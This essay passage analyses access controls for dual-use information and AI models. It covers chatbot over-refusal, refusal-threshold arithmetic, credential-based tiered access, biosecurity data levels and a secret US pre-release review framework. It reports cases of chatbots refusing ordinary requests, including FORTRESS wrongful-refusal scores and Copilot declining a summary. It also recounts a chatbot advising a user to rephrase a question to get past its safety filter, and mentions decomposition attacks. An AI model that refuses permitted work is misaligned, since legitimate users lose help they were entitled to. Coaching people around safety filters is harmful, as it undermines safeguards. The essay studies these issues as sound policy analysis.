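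User complaints add some detail that the percentages leave out. In *When AI Rejects Your Questions*, Bryson describes asking a chatbot whether anyone had published a paper on using digital microfluidics for electroporation. Digital microfluidics moves tiny droplets on a chip, and electroporation uses an electric pulse to open cells so that genetic material can enter. The chatbot refused to answer, but Bryson then found a relevant paper in a chemistry journal with an ordinary search.

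When Bryson asked for an explanation, the chatbot replied that the combination of terms had probably triggered a safety filter. That is plausible, but the answer could be a guess, because a chatbot may not have access to the filter's reasons. The chatbot also suggested rephrasing the question, for example by asking about physical constraints instead of how to build the device. If the advice works, getting past the filter depends partly on knowing what triggers it. Bryson would prefer a system that gave more trust to people connected through a university network, a simple form of verified identity.

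Gatekeepers can also respond differently to the same request. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot refused to summarise a published article and a report about the use of AI in the war in Gaza, and refused again when El Touny repeated the request later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all provided summaries.

This one user's experience doesn't establish that Copilot made a mistake. Microsoft may have had a rule against summarising such material, and outsiders can't tell without seeing its rules. Complaints in general are also limited as evidence because they come almost entirely from people who were refused. Someone who receives an answer that the rules forbid has no reason to report it.

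### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Even a very accurate gatekeeper will refuse more harmless requests than harmful ones if harmful requests are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and that it refuses 99% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the rest. It would refuse about 10 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones.

The gatekeeper will catch 9.9 harmful requests on average. It will also refuse about 5,000 of the 999,990 legitimate requests (0.5%), so only about one in 500 refusals will stop a harmful request.

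Each of the other rows in this table changes one number.

| Situation | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests refused | Share of refusals that are of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.1 | 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Catches 90% instead of 99% | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 560 |
| Wrongly refuses 0.05% instead of 0.5% | 0.1 | 500 | 1 in 50 |
| 1,000 harmful requests instead of 10 | 10 | 5,000 | 1 in 6 |

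For legitimate requesters, the rate of wrongful refusal matters most. Cutting it to a tenth would save 4,500 of them from being refused, and improving the catch rate would not help them. For people whom misuse could harm, the catch rate matters most, because a fall from 99% to 90% lets through ten times as many harmful requests. Determined users sometimes get past safeguards, so the catch rate may be lower in real use than in tests.

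The last row shows why the same gatekeeper could work well in one place and badly in another. A refusal is a reasonable warning sign where harmful requests are fairly common, but it is almost no evidence against the person who asked where they are very rare. In that case, a holder who reported every refused requester to the police would accuse about 500 innocent people for each guilty one.

Rarity also makes overall accuracy useless as a measure, as it nearly did with the cables. The gatekeeper in the first row is right 99.5% of the time, but one that granted every request would be right 99.999% of the time and stop no misuse.

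Having people check the refusals would help, but if each check took ten minutes, the 5,000 or so refusals would take about 835 hours. The reviewers would also see some 500 wrongly refused requests for every harmful one, so they may come to expect every alarm to be false and start approving requests without reading them carefully.

### Choosing the threshold

Adjusting a classifier's threshold to reduce wrongful refusals increases wrongful releases, and vice versa. A better classifier can reduce both, but its operator still has to choose a threshold.

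Suppose the gatekeeper in the example has three settings. The lenient one catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless ones. The middle one keeps the original rates, catching 99% and wrongly refusing 0.5%. The strict one catches 99.9% and wrongly refuses 2%.

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one prevents 0.9 wrongful releases per million requests and adds about 4,500 wrongful refusals, or 5,000 for each release prevented. Moving from middle to strict prevents only 0.09 more releases and adds about 15,000 wrongful refusals, or roughly 167,000 for each release prevented. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the harmful request could lead to, which we can't determine by measuring the classifier.

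The trade can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that the access rule forbids a request, *L* the harm from a wrongful release, and *R* the harm from a wrongful refusal. Granting the request has an expected harm of *p* × *L*, and refusing it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *R*. Refusal is the better choice when

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *L*)

If a wrongful release is 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the gatekeeper should refuse any request with more than a 1% chance of being forbidden. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Somebody who sets the threshold at 1% has therefore treated one wrongful release as being as bad as 99 wrongful refusals, perhaps without meaning to. These thresholds assume that the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, which developers would have to check.

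Whoever sets the threshold makes policy, even if the job looks technical. Stehle and colleagues report that their thresholds of 0.10 and 0.90 came from a target of 1% error in testing. Under such a target, releasing the name of a confidential source counts the same as withholding a routine trade report, despite the difference in harm.

AI companies have made very different choices about what their models refuse. *FORTRESS* (2025), by Christina Knight and colleagues at Scale AI, tested models on 500 dangerous requests, on subjects including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a harmless version of each. It scored each model out of 100 for the risk in its answers and for refusing harmless requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 for risk and 22 for wrongful refusal, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66 and 1, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 78 and almost 0. A scientist would probably have ranked the three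 in the opposite order from a potential victim of misuse. Differences in training account for some of the gap in scores, and companies have since replaced these models.

Choosing a threshold is harder for a shared gatekeeper because it serves information holders with different risks. A threshold strict enough for pathogen research would block many harmless requests for electricity readings. The rule-setter could use a separate threshold for each type of information, but would then have to decide how much each type of mistake matters. It would have to make that decision in public for the affected groups to have any say.

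### When human reviewers disagree

All the agreement figures for DUOS and the cables treat human decisions as correct. The second check of the cables shows why that can be a mistake. Reviewers rejected about 170 of the 405 withholdings they examined. The department investigated and concluded that the reviewers had misread the guidance on declassification. Agreement improved after the department explained the policy to them again.

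The model may therefore have applied the rule better than the people checking it. But the department that decided who was right had also built the model. A more convincing test would give the disputed cables to new reviewers who didn't know which decision was the model's. Mistakes by the department's own reviewers could also affect later decisions, because the department retrains the model on their judgements.

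Earlier research found similar problems with the original decisions to classify documents. Schneier's *Automatically Identifying Government Secrets* quotes a study by Renato Rocha Souza and colleagues of nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s. Their algorithms could identify 90% of the classified cables, with fewer than 11% false positives. Among the errors, the researchers found many cables that officials seemed to have classified unnecessarily, and others that officials should have classified but hadn't. These cases counted as errors by the algorithms, even though the officials were probably wrong.

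Data access committees have the same difficulty, as their different readings of "commercial use" suggest, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues note that no common procedure governs their work. Committee members seem to recognise this. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (2023) reports a survey in which 71% named more consistent reviews as a benefit of software. But consistency is also a risk, because a machine that misreads a rule will misread it in every case, while the mistakes of separate committees vary.

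Human disagreement also limits the score that any machine can achieve. Suppose two reviewers each decide the same 1,000 requests and disagree on 80. A machine can match both reviewers on the other 920 but only one of them on each of the 80, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 96%. A machine that scored 99% against a single reviewer might have copied that reviewer's peculiarities.

Testers should therefore have several people decide the same requests independently, and publish how often those people agree beside the figure for the machine. Some disagreements will come from slips that a second reading can correct. Others will arise because reasonable people read a rule differently, for example when deciding whether a study of obesity counts as diabetes research. Counting the machine's decisions in such cases as errors would be misleading, because there is no correct answer until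 somebody with authority over the rule decides what it means.

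## Should the answer depend on who is asking?

A virologist working on a vaccine and someone who hopes to start an epidemic might both ask an AI model which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. If their requests matched word for word, even a perfect classifier couldn't tell them apart, because they would differ only in who was asking and why.

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) uses this question to argue that a gatekeeper needs more than the text of a request. Refusing both people denies the vaccine researcher a useful answer. Answering both allows a decomposition attack, in which someone breaks a plainly harmful question into ordinary-looking parts and asks them one at a time.

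A stated purpose doesn't solve this, since anyone can invent one. According to Wybitul, existing safeguards that consider context mostly infer it from the conversation. Trustworthy evidence has to come from outside the conversation, for example from a laboratory that confirms it employs the person asking.

### What a credential adds

A credential helps because it changes the probability that a request is harmful. Suppose a gatekeeper receives 5,000 questions about advanced virology, 10 of them from people who intend harm (these numbers are invented). Based on the text alone, each question has a 0.2% chance of being harmful. If the rule-setter sets the refusal threshold at 0.5%, the gatekeeper will answer all of them.

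Now suppose that laboratories have confirmed the identity of 4,000 of these requesters, and that only one of the 4,000 intends harm. The chance that a requester intends harm falls to 0.025% for this group and rises to 0.9% for the other 1,000. With the same threshold, the gatekeeper would answer the first group and refuse the second, which would stop nine of the ten harmful requests.

It would also refuse 991 people who meant no harm, about a fifth of all legitimate requesters. If the access rule requires a confirmed affiliation, these refusals don't count as wrongful, because the gatekeeper has applied the rule correctly. A holder could therefore publish a very low error rate while turning away every scientist without an institution.

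Rules of this kind create tiered access. Requesters get more access if their identity and purpose are verified, and less if the information is more hazardous.

### Access controls for an AI model

Wybitul's scheme for a chatbot works as follows:

1. The operator defines risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes the credential that each one requires, so that people can obtain it in advance.
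2. A user asks a question, and the model begins to answer.
3. A classifier checks whether the answer belongs to one of the risk categories.
4. If it does, the system checks whether the user has the right credential.
5. The model either continues or stops.

Everyday questions would need no credential, and the model would refuse plainly harmful questions from anyone. Wybitul suggests starting with a single high-risk category that includes advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity. Users would qualify with an email address from their organisation and confirmation from one of its authorised representatives. Outside firms that already verify identities would check both. Some AI companies now run similar trusted-access programmes.

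The response would also depend on how confident the classifier is. An unverified user whose question clearly leads to high-risk content would get a refusal that explains which credential is missing. In borderline cases, the model would keep writing and the system would log the exchange for later review. This is a weak point, because the parts of a decomposition attack are likely to be borderline, and the user would already have the answers by the time anyone reviewed them.

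An ordinary classifier could do the third step, but Wybitul also proposes building the check into the model. A training technique called gradient routing would concentrate what the model learns about virology in a small module with its own gate. The gate would open whenever the model needed that knowledge, triggering the credential check. Wybitul notes that this still needs testing in large language models. The whole scheme is a concept, so its error rates are unknown.

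### Five levels for pathogen data

Wybitul leaves others to decide which subjects need a credential and how strong it should be. Two frameworks published in 2026 contain proposed answers for biology.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for data that developers could use to train AI models. It argues that what a model can do depends closely on its training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants), and the model performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses. When some of the paper's authors trained it further on human viruses, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Leaving data out therefore offers little protection if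 anyone can download the data and train the model on it.

| Level | Data that could teach an AI system about | Access control | Examples of technical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which is most of biology | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Audit logs, limits on download volume |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or evade detection | Identity accreditation | Hardware keys, watermarks |
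| BDL-3 | How viruses that could infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the specific use | Secure research environment, decoy data |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity | Pre-screening | As for BDL-3, plus facial recognition |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to the data, and only results that pass a check could leave. OpenSAFELY already gives researchers access to English health records this way, though not for large-scale AI training.

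The framework covers only newly created data. One practical reason, according to the biosecurity specialist Jaime Yassif, is that scientists have yet to generate most of the data that future biological models will need. Trying to remove data that is already public would probably fail and could harm research and public health.

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the classification rules. The scientist in charge of a project would classify its data before collecting any. A local or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board would review the most worrying types of experiment itself. The rules would bind private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Bloomfield and colleagues don't want the NIH to be in charge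 permanently, because it funds much of the research it would be judging, but they would accept temporary NIH rules if Congress is slow.

They also want rules that leave little room for interpretation. They criticise US policies that have scientists judge whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase. The Board would have to replace it with lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. Until then, two committees could easily put the same dataset at different levels.

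The order of the levels could also be wrong. It assumes that a model needs data about how a virus behaves, such as how well it binds to human cells, before it can predict that behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If such models work well in general, BDL-1 sequences could be nearly as hazardous as BDL-3 data.

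### What the 100 researchers endorsed

Press reports in February 2026 suggested wide support for the framework. *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) described an open letter in which more than 100 researchers called for safeguards on high-risk biological data. *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed a framework for governing such data.

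They probably signed something broader. The statement followed a 2025 conference marking the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting, where scientists had discussed precautions for genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) calls the statement an "entreaty" to prevent misuse of AI systems. Yassif, who signed it, recalls that it called for a wide range of technical and policy measures. The signatures are good evidence that many experts want some control over dangerous data, but much weaker evidence that they would agree on five levels or on what belongs in each.

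### Four levels for biological AI tools

The second framework, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, covers the AI tools themselves. Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats. They studied six organisations that had introduced or considered access controls, interviewed 15 other people and held a workshop on a draft.

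Carter and Butchello's rules depend on how a person would access the tool as well as on how dangerous it is. Someone who downloads the full model can remove its safeguards and pass it on. Someone who uses it through an API (an interface to a model that runs on the host's computers) can do neither, and the host can monitor their requests. The rules therefore require a less demanding check for API users.

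| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, with no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
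| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on variants | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

The checks accumulate:

- To show that they are identifiable and legitimate, users confirm an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group.
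- To show a reason for access, they also prove their identity more firmly, for example in a video call or with a government document. The host looks for a link to the scientific community, such as publications or conference talks.
- To show a specific project, they supply evidence such as a grant or proof of institutional oversight. The host may also contact a colleague who knows about the plans.

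Only the last of these checks tests purpose in much detail. The first shows little more than where someone works. Companies that make DNA to order check their riskiest customers more thoroughly, often asking for signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer.

Under the NTI framework, developers decide how risky their own tools are, ideally with help from biosecurity experts. A tool should get a higher risk level if its developers trained it on new experimental data, if it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms. Developers must use judgement to assess these factors, and they have reasons to choose a low level. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic who serves on promotion committees, points out that universities reward openly released code and models, and that most committees wouldn't give similar credit for a managed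 release. Hosting a tool for years also costs money. The Pathogen Data Board would be less exposed to these incentives, but it doesn't exist, whereas developers can adopt NTI's framework now.

### A working case: the protein files at IBBIS

One tiered system is already in use. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science*. They had used openly available AI software to redesign harmful proteins, and found that DNA manufacturers' screening tools couldn't reliably detect the new versions. They then developed and deployed patches that greatly improved detection.

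Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how researchers on the project, which began in late 2023, borrowed a practice from cybersecurity. They worked confidentially with partners for ten months and didn't publish until the patches were in wide use. The proteins they redesigned on a computer included ricin, a poison from castor beans.

Publishing the methods and results could help someone find the remaining gaps. The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. The team decided to publish a paper that anyone could read and have the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, hold the sensitive data and code.

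Researchers who want the files tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts then judges whether each applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. Approved users sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. The files fall into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.

Under the arrangement, IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the programme permanently. *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

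Microsoft's description doesn't name the committee's members or explain how they would know a risk had subsided. This matters because declassification can't be undone, and a committee that waits for complete safety may never release anything. A fixed date for reviewing each tier would at least force a decision.

The committee consists of people, so the system is not an automated gatekeeper, and its cost suggests that a similar system would be hard to run on a large scale. Carter and Butchello describe a small, unnamed international organisation with very similar files that expected to spend staff time on every applicant, and possibly to pay lawyers for data agreements and advice on export controls. That is manageable for one study's data, but an AI company with millions of users would need a machine to handle nearly all the checks.

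### Scientists without the right institution

Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at wealthy, established institutions. A new laboratory in a poorer country may be little known, with few publications and no biosafety office to sign a form. Independent researchers may have no institution. The people refused could include scientists who live where outbreaks are most likely to begin.

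They suggest flexible criteria, free or cheap access and, on the advice of one interviewee, having a person consider unusual applications. They also argue that an API can make access fairer than an open download, because running a large model requires powerful computers and technical skill that many laboratories lack. This is a good argument for tools that would otherwise be hard to run, but an API doesn't help a scientist who fails the check to use it.

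If the operator accepts a "reasonable explanation" in place of a university email address, a dishonest applicant can offer one too. Local scientific academies or public health laboratories could vouch for people they know, so the operator wouldn't have to rely on an independent researcher's word alone. Whatever the criteria, the operator should publish how many applicants it refuses by country and type of institution, since an error rate wouldn't show these numbers.

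### The privacy of requesters

People can usually download a public dataset without explaining anything. Under tiered access, someone has a record of who asked for what. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests could make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. Scientists abroad might also avoid a platform run by the US government. A shared gatekeeper would increase the danger, because its logs would show what people at many institutions were working on.

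Some of the proposed safeguards are themselves intrusive. The controls for BDL-3 include behavioural biometrics, which identify people by how they type and move a cursor. These need months of observation to work.

It should be possible to limit what the gatekeeper learns. A laboratory could issue a credential that confirms someone works there without giving a name. It would keep the list of names and disclose one only after evidence of misuse. This suits the lower tiers best, because at the highest tier the gatekeeper has to examine a specific project, and its description may identify the scientist anyway.

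### Forged and misused credentials

An institutional email address is weak evidence, since students have them and criminals can steal them. *Know your scientist*, a 2026 proposal modelled on banks' defences against money laundering, relies on several layers of checks. Institutions vouch for their researchers, software screens the model's outputs, and the operator watches for suspicious patterns over time. A forger would have to get past all of them. But the first layer makes the fairness problem worse, because people without an institution have nobody to vouch for them.

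Bloomfield and colleagues describe patterns worth noticing, such as a surge in downloads a week before someone leaves a job, or access from an unexpected country. A system can detect these without reading anyone's work. But operators don't yet have good records of normal behaviour to compare them with, so a scientist who travels to a conference might set off an alarm.

Identity checks can't stop a genuine scientist who has bad intentions. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked at a US Army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although he died before any trial. He would have passed almost any check on his affiliation, and probably one on his purpose too. Trusted research environments offer some protection because they limit what even an approved user can take away.

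### Would it have slowed the response to COVID-19?

The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the Biosecurity Data Levels to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus openly on 10 January. Within weeks, groups around the world were studying how its spike protein binds to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

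The post suggests that much of this work would have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4, since it linked changes in the virus to its ability to enter cells and escape antibodies. Bloomfield and colleagues anticipate the problem and would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But in January 2020, nobody knew how significant the outbreak would become. An expert panel would have had to decide before the evidence was clear, and might not have convened yet.

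This is a thought experiment, so it can't show how many days of delay the rules would have caused. The genome itself would probably have been BDL-1, which doesn't require approval for each use, and vaccine companies could have qualified for the higher levels. The rules would mainly have delayed the functional studies and the laboratories that had never applied for access because they hadn't worked on coronaviruses before.

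Two changes would reduce the delay. Governments could approve laboratories in advance, so that they didn't have to wait for approval during an emergency. Governments could also make the exception automatic, for example by lifting restrictions as soon as a public health agency confirms that a new virus is spreading between people. An automatic exception would sometimes release data about a virus that soon disappeared, and nobody could restrict that data again. The rule-setter would have to decide beforehand how many such releases to accept in exchange for a faster response to the next pandemic.

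## Who sets the rules today?

The Pathogen Data Board is only a proposal, but AI companies already write the rules for who may use their most capable models and what information those users may get. Since June 2026, US officials have also influenced who may use some new models first, under a framework that the government refuses to publish.

### Anthropic's two versions of one model

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions with different levels of safeguards, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes Fable as the publicly accessible version of Mythos. Fable might therefore refuse a question about breaking into a computer network while Mythos answers it.

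Anthropic published its conclusions about Mythos in a system card, a report on a model's capabilities and safety tests. It concluded that Mythos without safeguards could greatly help attackers who already had substantial resources, but that the model had not reached the threshold Anthropic itself had set for novel chemical or biological weapons.

This is a simple form of tiered access. By the end of June, US agencies were helping to choose who could use the upper tier.

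### OpenAI's limits on hacking and biology

OpenAI sets different limits on GPT-6 Astra for different users. In September 2026, the model became the first that OpenAI classified as "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's announcements that month, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full capabilities. OpenAI plans to give more users access with looser safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

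OpenAI has a separate model for biology, GPT-Rosalind, which only approved users can use. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) describes two tracks through which the company widened access in May 2026. In one, OpenAI sponsors outside developers who build defensive tools, such as those for early outbreak detection. In the other, it admits selected public health and biodefence bodies from the United States and allied countries. Early users include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which is using the model in work on vaccines against an Ebola strain that has none.

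Buntz reports that OpenAI briefed the White House and several agencies but was setting its own terms for access. The article lists the kinds of work OpenAI wants to support, but gives no criteria a laboratory could use to tell whether it would qualify. Carter and Butchello's framework for NTI at least specifies the evidence applicants need for each level.

Both companies can change these rules by announcing new ones. Unlike the group that maintains the DUO codes, OpenAI didn't have to invite public comment before it opened GPT-Rosalind to more users or restricted Astra.

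### The case for company discretion

There are good reasons to let companies set the rules. They know their models better than anyone else, since they have the internal test results and can see how people try to get around the safeguards. They can also act quickly. If someone finds a new way to extract dangerous answers, a company can tighten a classifier's threshold the next day, while a public body might need weeks to approve the change.

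However, the need for speed justifies only letting a company act first, and an outside body can still review the decision later. The company could tighten a rule at once, and the outside body could confirm or reverse the change within a month.

Liability is a third reason. A company that could have to pay for the harm its model causes has an incentive to be careful, and it seems fair to let it control that risk. But while the victim of a wrongful release might sue, a biologist who loses a week to a wrongful refusal almost certainly couldn't. In the formula for choosing a threshold, the company's own *R* is therefore smaller than the harm a wrongful refusal does to everyone, which encourages the company to refuse too much.

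Its *L* may also be too small, because a company can't lose more than it owns and a pandemic could cost far more. Competition for customers also discourages refusals. These pressures work in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to balance at the threshold best for the public.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process for reviewing models before release:

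1. Security agencies develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above the threshold, in consultation with other officials.
3. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners".
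4. Developers and the government select those partners together.

This part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence for AI models. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that disagreed with the NSA director would need to rely on another law in court.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, and the order sets no limit on how long they may use it before the public can. The order also concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking might never count as covered.

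The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract attackers. The recursive oversight problem therefore also arises when the government is the third party.

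The NSA director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that under this arrangement nobody outside can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors while the agencies keep the final decision. OpenAI similarly defines "Critical" and then decides whether one of its models meets that definition.

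The order also called for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House launched in July as GOLD EAGLE. News of a flaw is dual-use, because it helps defenders fix the software and helps attackers exploit it. The clearinghouse therefore has to decide who hears about each flaw first, but the White House hasn't named the participants or published the terms.

### The June shutdown

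On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, export controls. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a US non-profit filed in a lawsuit over the framework, describes a directive to Anthropic. The company suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide within 90 minutes. According to the complaint, the government had never used this authority to control access to an AI model.

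The Commerce Department's directive was aimed only at foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an essay by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who explains that Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality on a large scale and so had to shut out everyone.

A limited set of trusted partners that government agencies had designated regained access to Mythos first. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The two dates are 18 days apart, though De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counts 19, presumably by including both. De Mooy adds that Anthropic's customers had no warning and no defined way to get the service back.

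### Is the review voluntary?

OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6, was also restricted. On 26 June, the company confirmed media leaks that the model would at first go only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from the administration. The restriction lasted about two weeks.

Critics with different politics agree that the framework is not truly voluntary. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had in practice created involuntary pre-approval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

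On the other side, an analysis in the law and policy journal Just Security argues that the government couldn't lawfully impose a licence without a statute, that the order invokes none, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

Both views could be correct. A court can block a licensing scheme only if somebody challenges it, and De Mooy suggests that AI companies have probably concluded that resisting would hurt them more than complying. A company that had just watched a competitor lose its two newest models in 90 minutes would have reason to agree to a request. But this is an inference about motives, and some companies may have wanted the government's help testing a dangerous model.

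### Who the approved organisations are

In August, De Mooy estimated that about 100 organisations had approved access. The government hasn't published their names or the criteria for selecting them. A hospital or a small security firm therefore can't tell whether it would qualify, or whether a competitor already has access.

Government records give some idea of how the selection works. In the lawsuit, officials had to list the documents they were withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list. It includes 28 messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before release. The government says it is withholding them because the partners' names come from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes.

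This suggests that the companies' customers are the main candidates. If so, an organisation that does no business with a leading AI company may have no way to be considered, however useful its work.

The first message is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI confirmed the limits on GPT-5.6, but the framework is dated 31 July. Officials were therefore approving partners for five weeks before the version of the framework they now withhold existed. They may have had a draft or other instructions.

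The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to consult the security agencies and publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Officials would make the individual decisions, but applicants could see the standard. Such criteria could still favour large companies, as they can with biological tools, unless the institute wrote them with smaller organisations in mind.

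### The secret framework and the lawsuit

On 3 August, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but wouldn't describe it. The official reportedly added that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also declined to disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it. A month later, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had read the rules in a preview that largely left out open-source developers.

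Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), along with records of the participants and the legal authority for the review. On 1 September, it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and a Commerce Department bureau. Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to release all non-exempt records by 30 September.

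The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports. Apart from the 28 messages, these were:

- A seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
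- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government cites as its record on the legal authority for the programme.

The government withheld the framework partly under FOIA's national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information. This is hard to reconcile with what the official told reporters in August. The order classifies the testing process but not the framework. The framework may have been classified later, or the official may have been mistaken.

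The draft order is surprising evidence of legal authority, since a president can't create a power by ordering agencies to use it. However, it includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel that may refer to a statute. Parts of that discussion could be legally privileged even if the rest of the programme were public.

As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal. FOIA is also a set of access rules, but Congress wrote them in public, agencies must name the exemption they rely on, and a judge can overrule the agencies' decisions. The organisations that want early access to an AI model have none of these protections.

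### The case for secrecy

The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) gives two defences of the secrecy: national security, and that the document is still changing.

The security argument for keeping the tests secret is strong. If the NSA published its questions, a developer could train a model to fail them, and a foreign government could learn which kinds of attack the agency had not thought of. There is also some reason to keep the list of partners secret, since publishing it could show attackers which banks or utilities lacked the newest defensive tools and would reveal the companies' customers.

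The case for secrecy is much weaker for the procedure than for the benchmark. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. De Mooy cites US export rules as a precedent. For decades, the government has published technical thresholds in those rules, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment secret. Companies could work out whether a rule applied to them without learning how officials would test their product.

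Publishing a threshold does let developers design models to stay just below it. De Mooy accepts that a threshold based on training computation, for instance, would miss models that become more capable through later training. Officials could still use the threshold to choose which models to examine, and then run secret tests on them.

Protect Democracy is asking for the text of the framework, the names of the participants and the criteria for access, but not the classified benchmarks. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also urged publication, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) praises the administration's efforts on AI before asking it to make the framework public.

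The second defence, that the document is still changing, doesn't justify withholding every version. The government could publish numbered releases, as GA4GH does with the DUO codes.

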